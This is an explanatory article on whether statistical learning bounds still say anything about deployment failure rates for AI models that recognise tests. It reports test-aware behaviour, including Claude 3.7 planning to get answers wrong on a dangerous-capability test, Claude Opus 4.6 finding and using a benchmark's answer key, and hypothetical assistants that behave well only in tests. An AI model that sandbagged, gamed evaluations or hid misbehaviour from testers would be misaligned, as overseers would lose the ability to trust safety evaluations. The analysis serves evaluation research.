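# Statistical learning guarantees for AI models that behave differently when tested

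## What a test score promises, and what a test-aware model does

Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that began in Russia in the 1960s, studies when a rule that fits some examples will also fit new ones. Its best-known results guarantee that if the examples come from a random process of the right kind, the error rate in a sample lies within a stated distance of the true error rate, with a probability that one can calculate. People who test AI models rely on the same reasoning. A developer gives a model test questions, counts the failures and treats the count as evidence of how the model will behave with its users. As O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness*, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds, and evaluations help developers judge whether a model has reached one.

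Some current models can distinguish tests from real use, and some of these behave differently when they detect a test. Whether a failure count is still informative for such a model depends on what the statistical guarantee assumes.

### Distributions, samples and risk

A probability distribution over inputs specifies how likely each possible input is. Two such distributions matter for testing an AI model. The deployment distribution covers the inputs the model receives in real use, such as requests for recipes, half-finished code, and occasional attempts to get help with a crime. The evaluation distribution is the one testers draw from. In practice, this may mean picking at random from a file of questions that a research team wrote. A sample is the set of inputs drawn.

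A sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every input is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives handwritten digits from many different writers as an example that comes close enough. Its counterexample is chemical compounds whose value as drugs is known, because laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully which compounds to test.

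A loss function assigns 1 to a failure and 0 to a success. The risk of a model $f$, written $R(f)$, is its expected loss, which here is the probability that the model fails on a new random input. The empirical risk $\hat{R}(f)$ is the share of failures in the sample. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because that would require knowing every possible input and its probability, whereas the empirical risk only requires counting. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a model generalises well if its risk and empirical risk are close. A model that generalises well can still fail often, for example on 40% of the sample and 41% of all inputs.

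Risk depends on both the model and the distribution. A model $f$ has risk $R_E(f)$ on the evaluation distribution and $R_D(f)$ on the deployment distribution, and by definition the two need not be equal.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from the evaluation distribution and the model fails on none of them. The empirical risk is zero, but the risk itself probably isn't, and the testers want to know how large it could be.

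A model with a true failure rate of $\varepsilon$ gets through $N$ independent prompts without a failure with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a rate of 1% and 1,000 prompts this comes to about 1 in 23,000, so a clean run would be a freak accident. For a rate of 0.1% it comes to 37%, which is no surprise at all. At the customary 5% level, the dividing line is the solution of

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives } \varepsilon \approx 0.003.$$

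The testers can therefore reject any failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit after $N$ clean trials is roughly $3/N$, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths and even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. The shortcut needs more than about 30 trials. With fewer, the exact formula is better, but the limit is still too high to rule out much. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when a software agent may act without human approval, puts the limit after ten clean approvals at 25.9%.

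The 95% describes the test procedure. If the model's true failure rate is above the limit, fewer than 5 in 100 such test runs will show no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model fails less than 0.3% of the time. That claim would also require a prior belief about the model.

Even if the 0.3% limit holds, it may not be low enough, because a model exactly at the limit would fail about 30 times in 10,000 uses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model causes a harm in 1% of responses, requiring 299 harm-free responses before certifying it keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. Common safety benchmarks have more prompts than that, but they are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms. This problem would exist even if models couldn't recognise tests, and more prompts would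 solve it if it were feasible to run enough of them.

The calculation also applies to a single model that the testers chose before they drew the prompts. A developer who tries thousands of variants on the same prompts and keeps the best may pick one that avoided failure by luck. Learning theory deals with this through capacity, a measure of how many different patterns of behaviour a class of models can produce on a given number of inputs (the VC dimension is the standard example). A lucky fit is less likely when capacity is low. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the approach as assuming nothing about the shape of the distribution and making the analysis relative to a chosen class of hypotheses.

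### From the test to real use

The arithmetic gives an upper limit only on $R_E(f)$, the failure rate on the evaluation distribution. Quoting 0.3% as a limit on failures among users also assumes that the failure rate in deployment is no higher than $R_E(f)$.

This premise is usually justified by assuming that the two distributions are the same. In textbook machine learning, that follows almost automatically. Researchers split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part, and suppose that future data will come from the same pool. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, call the i.i.d. requirement a cornerstone of this set-up, and note that moving models from research into products is difficult because the requirement often fails there. For generative AI, they consider it broken in a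 way that can't be fixed. Their complaint is mainly about the match between training data and test data, but an estimate of a failure rate needs the test to match real use, whether or not it matches the training data.

Kaur lists three conditions for inferring deployment behavior from a test: enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and a pass that is a sign of some underlying safety property "rather than of having learned to pass". The 0.3% figure addresses only the first condition. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* raises the same problem for human approval of an agent's actions. Clean approvals bound the agent's failure rate under review, but the operator wants to know its failure rate without review.

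*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. The company starts from even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once in use. The paper's "naïve safety case" assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on 1% of inputs, independently each time. A thousand clean tests then cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code as often in tests as in real use. Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant recognises every test and writes secure code in response. It is then certain to pass all 1,000 tests, as an aligned assistant would be, so the odds of misalignment stay even.

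### Recognition, changed behaviour and contamination

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell test inputs from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *EvalDetectBench*, leaving aside whether a model considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer. They showed models transcripts and asked whether each conversation came from an evaluation or from deployment; all twelve models did well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* uses the term to cover the change in behaviour as well. The narrower meaning is more useful for questions about failure rates, because an ability that a model never acts on does not change its failure rate. A test-aware model is one that recognises tests at least some of the time and also behaves differently when it does.

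In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) claim only that a test-aware model's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation context, whatever the mechanism. The word "aware" implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic, took a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model planned to get some answers wrong, but then reasoned that the set-up looked like a test of whether it would do that, and submitted correct answers. An evaluator who saw only the answers would not have known about the plan. Recognising a test can also make a model's score worse. A model may underperform to hide a dangerous skill or, as Li and colleagues note, misbehave because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

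Recognition also doesn't distort the estimate if it occurs just as often in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes this point about suspicion that arises from the task itself. If tasks have the same distribution in testing and deployment, a task that looks contrived will trigger the same reasoning in both, and the evaluation will still represent deployment reasonably well. Recognition can distort the estimate when a model identifies test inputs as tests more often than it does real inputs.

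Contamination is a different problem. Sculley and colleagues define it as the appearance of evaluation questions in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, where the score alone doesn't show how each of them got it. A contaminated model doesn't have to recognise that it is being tested. It would give the same memorised answer to any user who asked that question, and new questions of the same type would expose the gap in its knowledge. A test-aware model may never have seen the original questions, and replacing them doesn't help if the new ones still look like a test.

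Vishwarupe and colleagues use a borderline case, which Anthropic reported in March 2026, to distinguish contamination from test-aware behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was working through BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, when it guessed from the extreme specificity of the questions that it was being evaluated. It identified BrowseComp as the likely benchmark, located the answer key and used it. This was not contamination in the training-data sense, because the model obtained the answers during the test. It was test-aware behaviour, because the model recognised the test and changed what it did by looking up the answers.

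### The Volkswagen software

A system can behave differently when tested without reasoning or wanting anything. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only then. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, some of them emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, and in January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts.

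In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software and described a "defeat device" as having two components, one that monitors for signs that no test is under way and one that modifies the engine's behaviour when it finds them. Tests were easy to recognise because they follow public scripts. In the main American city-driving test, the car stands on rollers and follows a set speed profile for 1,877 seconds, over a nominal 11.04 miles. The software went into test mode at ignition if temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges, which was also true of ordinary drives. It then compared distance covered with time elapsed, and switched to its road settings once the car no longer fitted any stored test profile. Later versions held ten profiles, three of which included a check on whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees from neutral.

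The monitor could safely misclassify a real drive as a test, since this only reduced the car's performance a little, but the opposite error would have exposed the scheme. An earlier, even cruder device in General Motors' Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 checked only whether the air conditioning was on, because emissions tests at the time ran with it off.

Engineers intended the deception in these cars, but test-dependent behaviour can also arise without a designer. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to keep out fast replicators, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. Selection against whatever fails a test can thus favour test-dependent behaviour that nobody intended, and training an AI model against a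 set of evaluations is also a form of selection.

### What the guarantee would have to cover

More laboratory tests of a Volkswagen would have estimated its laboratory emissions more precisely. Those figures were correct, but people were wrong to assume they also applied on the road.

A statistical guarantee about an AI model can be true and still be misapplied, as when someone quotes a bound on $R_E(f)$ as a bound on $R_D(f)$. This is different from a bound on $R_E(f)$ that is itself false, or at least unsupported, because the sample was not random or because the testers picked the model by its score on the same sample without allowing for the choice. In those cases, $R_E(f)$ may exceed the bound far more often than the advertised 5% of the time.

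For test-aware models the question is then as follows. A developer chooses a model $f$ from a class of known, limited capacity, using inputs drawn i.i.d. from the evaluation distribution. Learning theory supplies a margin $\varepsilon$ such that, with 95% probability,

$$R_E(f) \le \hat{R}_E(f) + \varepsilon.$$

If $f$ may recognise tests and behave differently in them, can the developer still learn anything about $R_D(f)$, the failure rate in deployment, from this inequality or the limit on capacity behind it?

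## How capacity bounds work, and where they use the i.i.d. assumption

If the developer fixes the model before anyone draws the test prompts, the margin $\varepsilon$ follows from a short calculation that doesn't involve capacity.

### One fixed model

The "rule of three" covers only a run without failures. For any other count, the standard tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If testers draw $n$ prompts i.i.d. from the evaluation distribution and run one fixed model $f$ on them, then

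$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat{R}_E(f)-R_E(f)|\ge\varepsilon\,\right]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is 0.043 for 1,000 prompts. A model that fails on 12% of the prompts has a risk between 7.7% and 16.3%, with 95% confidence. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the model, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. The 4.3-point margin is much wider than the 0.3% limit after a run with no failures because the inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near 50%, where the count varies most by chance.

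The proof shows what each part of the i.i.d. assumption is for. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the model fails on prompt $i$ and 0 if it succeeds. The dangerous case is a sample that looks too good, with at least $n\varepsilon$ fewer failures than expected. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches $t$ with probability at most its average divided by $t$) gives, for any $s>0$,

$$\Pr\left[\sum_i \big(R_E(f)-Z_i\big)\ge n\varepsilon\right]\le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_i e^{s(R_E(f)-Z_i)}\right].$$

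- **Independence** allows the next step, which replaces the expectation of the product with the product of the expectations. If testers sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer, they would have one result rather than 1,000, and this step would fail.
- **Identical distribution** gives every $Z_i$ the same average, $R_E(f)$. Each difference $R_E(f)-Z_i$ then averages zero, and each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing $s=4\varepsilon$ makes the whole expression $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and the same argument for samples that look too bad supplies the factor of 2.
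- **A model fixed in advance** is necessary for both steps. If the developer picks the model after seeing the prompts, the model depends on all of them. Its results need not be independent even though the prompts are, and their average need not be $R_E(f)$. At the extreme, a model that has memorised the 1,000 correct answers has an empirical risk of zero, whatever its risk.

If the prompts came independently from several different distributions, the inequality would still hold for the average of the model's risks on those distributions. Testers need the prompts to be identically distributed so that this average equals $R_E(f)$.

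### The best of a thousand

Suppose the developer has 1,000 variants of a model, runs all of them on the same 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each variant separately, but the released variant's measured failure rate is probably lower than its true rate, because it was chosen for having the fewest failures. If every variant has a true failure rate of 50%, and their failures are unrelated, the best of them will typically show a rate of about 45%, which is 5 points too low and outside the 4.3-point margin.

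The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the developer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the $K$ variants. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}},$$

or about 7.3 points for $K=1{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$. With 95% probability this margin holds for all 1,000 variants at once, so it holds for the winner, however the developer picked it. This is uniform convergence. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* describes it as a "uniform law of large numbers": the ordinary law is enough for one fixed hypothesis, but a learning method can select different hypotheses depending on the data. The developer no longer has to fix the model in advance, only the list of candidates.

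### Classes with infinitely many models

Training adjusts numerical parameters, which in theory can take infinitely many values. A union bound that splits the allowed failure probability equally among infinitely many models gives no guarantee. VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead counts the patterns of success and failure that the models can produce on a finite sample. There are only finitely many of these patterns, even when the class of models is infinite.

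A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible yes/no labelling of them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side. Lines can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no placement of four points allows all sixteen. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter, so for these lines it is 3. For an AI model, the label can be whether the model fails on a given input.

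Sauer's lemma turns the VC dimension into a count. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

different labellings of $n$ inputs. For lines and four points, this limit is 15 instead of 16. For 1,000 points it is about 167 million, while the number of conceivable labellings has 302 digits. Once $n$ exceeds $d$, the limit grows only polynomially, so its logarithm stays small enough for a union bound.

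To use this count, the proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of the same size as the real one. If a model's failure rate on the real sample is far from its risk, its failure rate on the second sample is probably closer to the risk, so the two failure rates differ. So it is enough to show that large differences are rare, and these differences depend only on how the models label the inputs in the two samples. The proof then pairs each real input with an imaginary one and uses a coin toss to decide whether to swap them. The swaps leave all probabilities unchanged because the inputs are independent and come from one distribution, so this step uses both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. With the inputs held fixed, only the coin tosses are random. Each labelling has a very small chance of producing a large difference, and the union bound adds up those chances over all the labellings, whose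 number is limited by Sauer's lemma. The developer can choose any model in the class after seeing the data, but must have fixed the class beforehand.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give one version of the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ in a class of VC dimension $d$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat{R}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(d\left(\ln\frac{2n}{d}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

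The table applies the three formulas to 1,000 examples at 95% confidence.

| How the developer arrived at the model | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed it before the draw | 4.3 |
| Picked the best of 1,000 | 7.3 |
| Picked the best of 1,000,000 | 9.4 |
| Chose from a class of VC dimension 3 | 16 |
| Chose from a class of VC dimension 100 | 64 |
| Chose from a class of VC dimension above about 370 | more than 100 |

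Part of the jump to 16 points comes from loose constants in the VC proof, but the margin does grow with capacity. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the mapping from people's names to their telephone numbers as an example of something that may not make sense to learn. A model needs a large capacity to reproduce such a list, so its margin is large.

### The theorem of Blumer and colleagues

In 1989, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth calculated how many examples are enough when the chosen model makes no mistakes on them. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the theorem as follows. Suppose the true labelling rule belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$, and someone draws

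$$m\ge\frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

examples independently from a distribution, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class that labels all the examples correctly has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on that distribution. The number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of Hoeffding's $1/\varepsilon^2$, for the same reason that a clean run of tests gives a tighter limit than a run with some failures.

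*VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives a nearly matching lower bound, so the requirement is not just an artefact of the proof. For any learning method, there is a labelling rule in the class and a distribution for which fewer than $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples are not enough.

The theorem holds for every distribution, provided the examples are drawn from the same distribution that defines the error rate. Aaronson and colleagues compare this to testing students only on the types of problem they covered in class. Skalse explains that an input that is rare in the sample's distribution must also be rare later, so a learner can get such inputs wrong and still have a low error rate.

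Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how closely, on average, the best-fitting model in the class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the examples in the sample. A class that can match random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the sample. Because this measure depends on the actual examples, it can give a smaller margin than the VC dimension when the data are easy. The proof that turns it into a margin uses the same swaps between two samples, so it relies on the same i.i.d. assumption.

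### When capacity drops out

Developers usually train a model on one set of data, and testers then draw a new set of prompts. The model does not depend on the new prompts, so the 4.3-point margin applies without any capacity term, however many parameters the model has.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a capacity bound for language models. When they estimate a model's accuracy from its own training prompts, they subtract a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. When they instead use a separate labelled set of prompts that did not influence the choice of model, this penalty disappears, leaving only a Hoeffding term. The separate set may come from a different distribution, and the result then applies to accuracy on that distribution.

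Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, also note that bounds from held-out data depend only on held-out performance and sample size. They see this as a drawback, because labelled safety data are scarce and such bounds do not explain why a model generalises. But it is an advantage for someone who only wants to know the failure rate of a finished model.

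A limit on capacity thus lets a developer use the same examples both to choose a model and to estimate its risk. The limit narrows the gap between $\hat{R}_E(f)$ and $R_E(f)$, but a large enough fresh test narrows the same gap without a limit on capacity. Capacity matters again when test results influence the choice of model, for instance if a developer retrains after a bad score and tests on the same prompts again.

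### Why classical bounds are uninformative for large networks

For a finite class, the VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. A network with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, is one of at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ networks with the same architecture. A union bound over all of them would need about 18 trillion independent examples to give a margin of five percentage points.

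With realistic amounts of data, the formulas put the upper limit on the error rate above 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity are often vacuous for language models, as are many newer PAC-Bayes bounds when applied to a model's weights.

A vacuous bound is still true, and Skalse rejects the idea that VC theory doesn't apply to neural networks. The theorems cover the worst case, and a large network can express some labelling rules that it could learn only from an enormous number of examples. Such rules seldom come up in practice, but a VC bound has to allow for them because it depends on what the whole class of models can express, regardless of which model training finds.

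### Paying for description length

The union bound gave each of the 1,000 variants an equal share of the permitted 5% error. The shares can also be unequal, as long as the developer sets them before seeing the data and they add up to no more than the whole. If model $h$ receives a fraction $P(h)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

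Compression bounds give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. A model whose code is $L$ bits long receives $2^{-L}$, and the shares add up to at most 1 if no code is the beginning of another. With 1,000 examples, a model that takes 100 bits to describe has a margin of 19 points. A model that takes a million bits needs nearly 10 million examples for the same margin. The number of parameters matters only if it lengthens the description.

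PAC-Bayes bounds cover probability distributions over models, not only single models. The developer fixes a prior distribution $P$ before seeing the data and may choose any other distribution afterwards. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first. If the second distribution puts all its weight on one model $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$.

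Neither kind of bound restricts how the developer finds the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore first train a large-capacity "teacher" and then transfer its skill to a "student" with a very short description. The capacity term in the bound depends only on the student. But the prior and the coding scheme must not depend on the sample, and Lamb and colleagues point out that the same is true of the base model that the developer fine-tunes. If the base model's training data contained the examples used to compute the bound, the proof of the bound would no longer apply.

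### Language models, and a substitute for independence

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) contains the first informative bounds of this kind for language models. It lists three obstacles: tokens (the words or word fragments that a model predicts) are not independent, the usual measure of prediction error has no upper limit, and the models have far more parameters than the image classifiers in earlier work. The paper handled dependence by treating whole documents as the independent examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the models had to be extremely compressible for the bounds to be informative, and they wrote ungrammatical text.

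Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead and dropped the assumption that they are independent. Given the earlier tokens in a text, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value averages zero. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. Azuma's inequality bounds this total much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent results. Its proof breaks up the expectation of the product one token at a time, each time averaging over the next token given the earlier ones.

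With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, this produced informative bounds for models that people use. When LLaMA2-70B's weights are compressed to 2 bits each, its top guess for the next token is wrong at most 58% of the time. The bound for the smaller LLaMA2-7B is 47.5%. Random guessing would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

The martingale argument bounds an average over the contexts in the sample, with only the next token drawn afresh, so the guarantee does not extend to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, so a model can't do well by memorising. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is encouraging, but a correlation across one family of models does not guarantee performance on new prompts. The chat versions of LLaMA2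 had worse bounds than the base versions, and users usually interact with a chat version.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the martingale argument by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. When the loss varies little, the margin is roughly proportional to the model's description length per training token, rather than to its square root. They tested this on the openly available Pythia models, with 4 bits per parameter. In a typical case, they put the margin at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error), on top of a training loss of about 2. A bound becomes vacuous at about 11 nats, the loss from random guessing. They caution that their result covers only the prediction of single tokens in natural text, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more.

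*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives tighter bounds using a newer compression method. A student model trains on text that it generates itself, while a teacher model selects which samples it learns from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the selections can reconstruct it, so only the selections need to be recorded. These take few bits when the two models' predictions nearly match. For billion-parameter models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters, the bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit compression, even assuming that 4-bit compression does no damage, and they improve as models grow. They apply to the student, which only approximates the teacher.

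### Bounds on tasks and safety judgements

Other recent bounds apply to whole answers, which are closer to what an evaluation measures. Zhu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between about 440,000 and 2.5 million examples in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training.

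The analysis separates the uncertainty from sampling prompts from the uncertainty from sampling the model's answers to each prompt. Generating more answers per prompt reduces only the second. With 64 answers per prompt, the uncertainty about the answers was negligible, and the number of different prompts determined most of the statistical margin. Similarly, running a few prompts many times in a safety test reduces only the uncertainty about the model's answers to those prompts.

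Lamb and colleagues bounded the error rates of judges, models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing judges by changing very few numbers. In their most compact set-up, the changes to an 8-billion-parameter judge take up 80 bits. Changes this small gave informative bounds with as few as 792 examples. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 examples, the bounds on the error rate were between 17% and 23%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the common LoRA method made the judges 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate on that set, but its changes took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and the bounds were vacuous.

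Both results still require real use to resemble the sample. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds from training data apply only when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution. Lamb and colleagues' certificate for a judge remains valid only while the prompts come from the same distribution and the supervised model keeps the same weights, system prompt and method of generating text. They treat a change in any of these as a distribution shift.

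## Which assumption a test-aware model breaks

A test-aware model can satisfy every assumption behind the bound on $R_E(f)$. If its weights stay the same and it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, the bound holds for it as for any other model, and the mistake is applying the bound to deployment. Some test-aware models do break an assumption, though. Memory can make a model's results depend on each other. If a developer retrains a model on its results and then reuses the same prompts, the model is no longer fixed before the draw. Testers may also define the input too narrowly, leaving out something the model can see, such as the date or the available tools.

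### A fixed model that reads cues in the prompt

Suppose a model has fixed weights and keeps no memory between prompts. It treats some prompts as tests, perhaps because they are unusually tidy or describe an implausible company, and behaves better on those. Testers draw 1,000 prompts i.i.d. from the evaluation distribution and count the failures.

Whether the model fails on a prompt depends only on that prompt and on fresh randomness in generating the answer. Because the prompts are independent, the results are too, and each has the same average, $R_E(f)$, which is all Hoeffding's inequality needs. The proof does not depend on how the model arrives at its answer, so it holds even if the model first works out whether it is in a test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) call it a crucial but often overlooked property of ordinary testing that its validity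 depends only on i.i.d. sampling and requires no assumptions about the model's structure. They add that performance on one distribution provides no principled guarantee about any other.

### The gap between the two risks

Let the model take a test input for a test with probability $q_T$, and a deployment input for a test with probability $q_D$. It fails at rate $a$ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate $b$ when it thinks the input is real. Assume for now that $a$ and $b$ do not otherwise depend on the setting, so that a prompt the model takes for real is equally likely to cause a failure whether it came from a tester or a user. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

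$$R_E(f)=q_T\,a+(1-q_T)\,b,\qquad R_D(f)=q_D\,a+(1-q_D)\,b,$$

and subtracting the first from the second gives

$$R_D(f)-R_E(f)=(q_T-q_D)(b-a).$$

The first factor is the recognition advantage and the second is the behaviour gap. If either is zero, the two risks are equal.

Suppose the model recognises 95% of test inputs and mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests. It fails on 0.1% of the inputs it takes for tests and on 20% of those it takes for real. Then

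$$R_E(f)=0.95\times0.1\%+0.05\times20\%\approx1.1\%,$$
$$R_D(f)=0.05\times0.1\%+0.95\times20\%\approx19.0\%.$$

With 10,000 test prompts, the margin is about 1.4 points. Testers who measure a failure rate of 1.1% can report an upper limit of 2.5%, which is correct for the evaluation distribution. A million prompts would lower the limit to about 1.2%, but it would still apply only to that distribution, and users would still see a failure rate of 19.0%.

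The model's failures in testing are concentrated on the prompts it mistakes for real use. Of the 10,000 prompts, it takes about 500 for real and fails on about 100 of them. It takes the other 9,500 for tests and fails on about 10. Testers who see only inputs and outputs don't know which prompts the model took for real, so the 110 failures look much the same to them as those of a model that fails on 1.1% of all prompts.

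The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| The model | $q_T$ | $q_D$ | $a$ | $b$ | Evaluation risk | Deployment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises most tests and behaves better in them | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% | 19.0% |
| Recognises about a quarter of tests | 26% | 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| Suspects a test just as often in real use | 95% | 95% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
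| Recognises tests but behaves the same | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Recognises most tests and behaves worse in them | 95% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 19.0% | 1.1% |

The recognition rates of 26% and 1% are loosely based on Anthropic's findings, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite. Its researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The failure rates in that row are invented.

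Other estimates of recognition rely on what models write. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs of evaluation awareness are 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment evaluations as in production traffic. But the identity depends on the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. If such signs appeared in 0.01% of production traffic, they would appear in 1% to 10% of tests, and the recognition advantage would be at most 10 points. However, a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer reports similar levels of written signs in its safety tests and on deployment prompts, except on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). If the written signs are a good proxy, Beam's recognition advantage on the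 other tests is close to zero.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, also writes deployment risk as a mixture of two failure rates weighted by a hidden yes/no variable that the model computes from its input. The variable need not relate to tests. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. The formula holds for this car too, with "no snow" in place of "looks like a test", so it doesn't distinguish concealment from a gap in coverage. The remedies differ, because testers who know about the snow can add snowy roads, but they may not know which features of a prompt reveal that it is a test.

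### When the failure rates depend on the setting

The assumption that $a$ and $b$ are the same in both settings is strong. Safety testers often write prompts that are more likely than ordinary requests to cause failures, so a model may fail less in deployment simply because users ask for easier things.

Write $a_E$ and $b_E$ for the two failure rates on test inputs and $a_D$ and $b_D$ for the rates on deployment inputs. The difference between the risks then has three parts:

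$$R_D-R_E=(q_T-q_D)(b_E-a_E)+q_D(a_D-a_E)+(1-q_D)(b_D-b_E).$$

The first part is the effect of recognition. The second and third are the effects of differences between test and real prompts, the second among prompts the model takes for tests and the third among prompts it takes for real. Suppose the model from the worked example fails on 20% of the test prompts it takes for real, but on only 2% of the real prompts it takes for real, because few users ask for anything dangerous. The model is just as test-aware as before and the first part is still 17.9 points, but the third part is −17.1 points, so the deployment risk is 1.9% instead of 19.0%.

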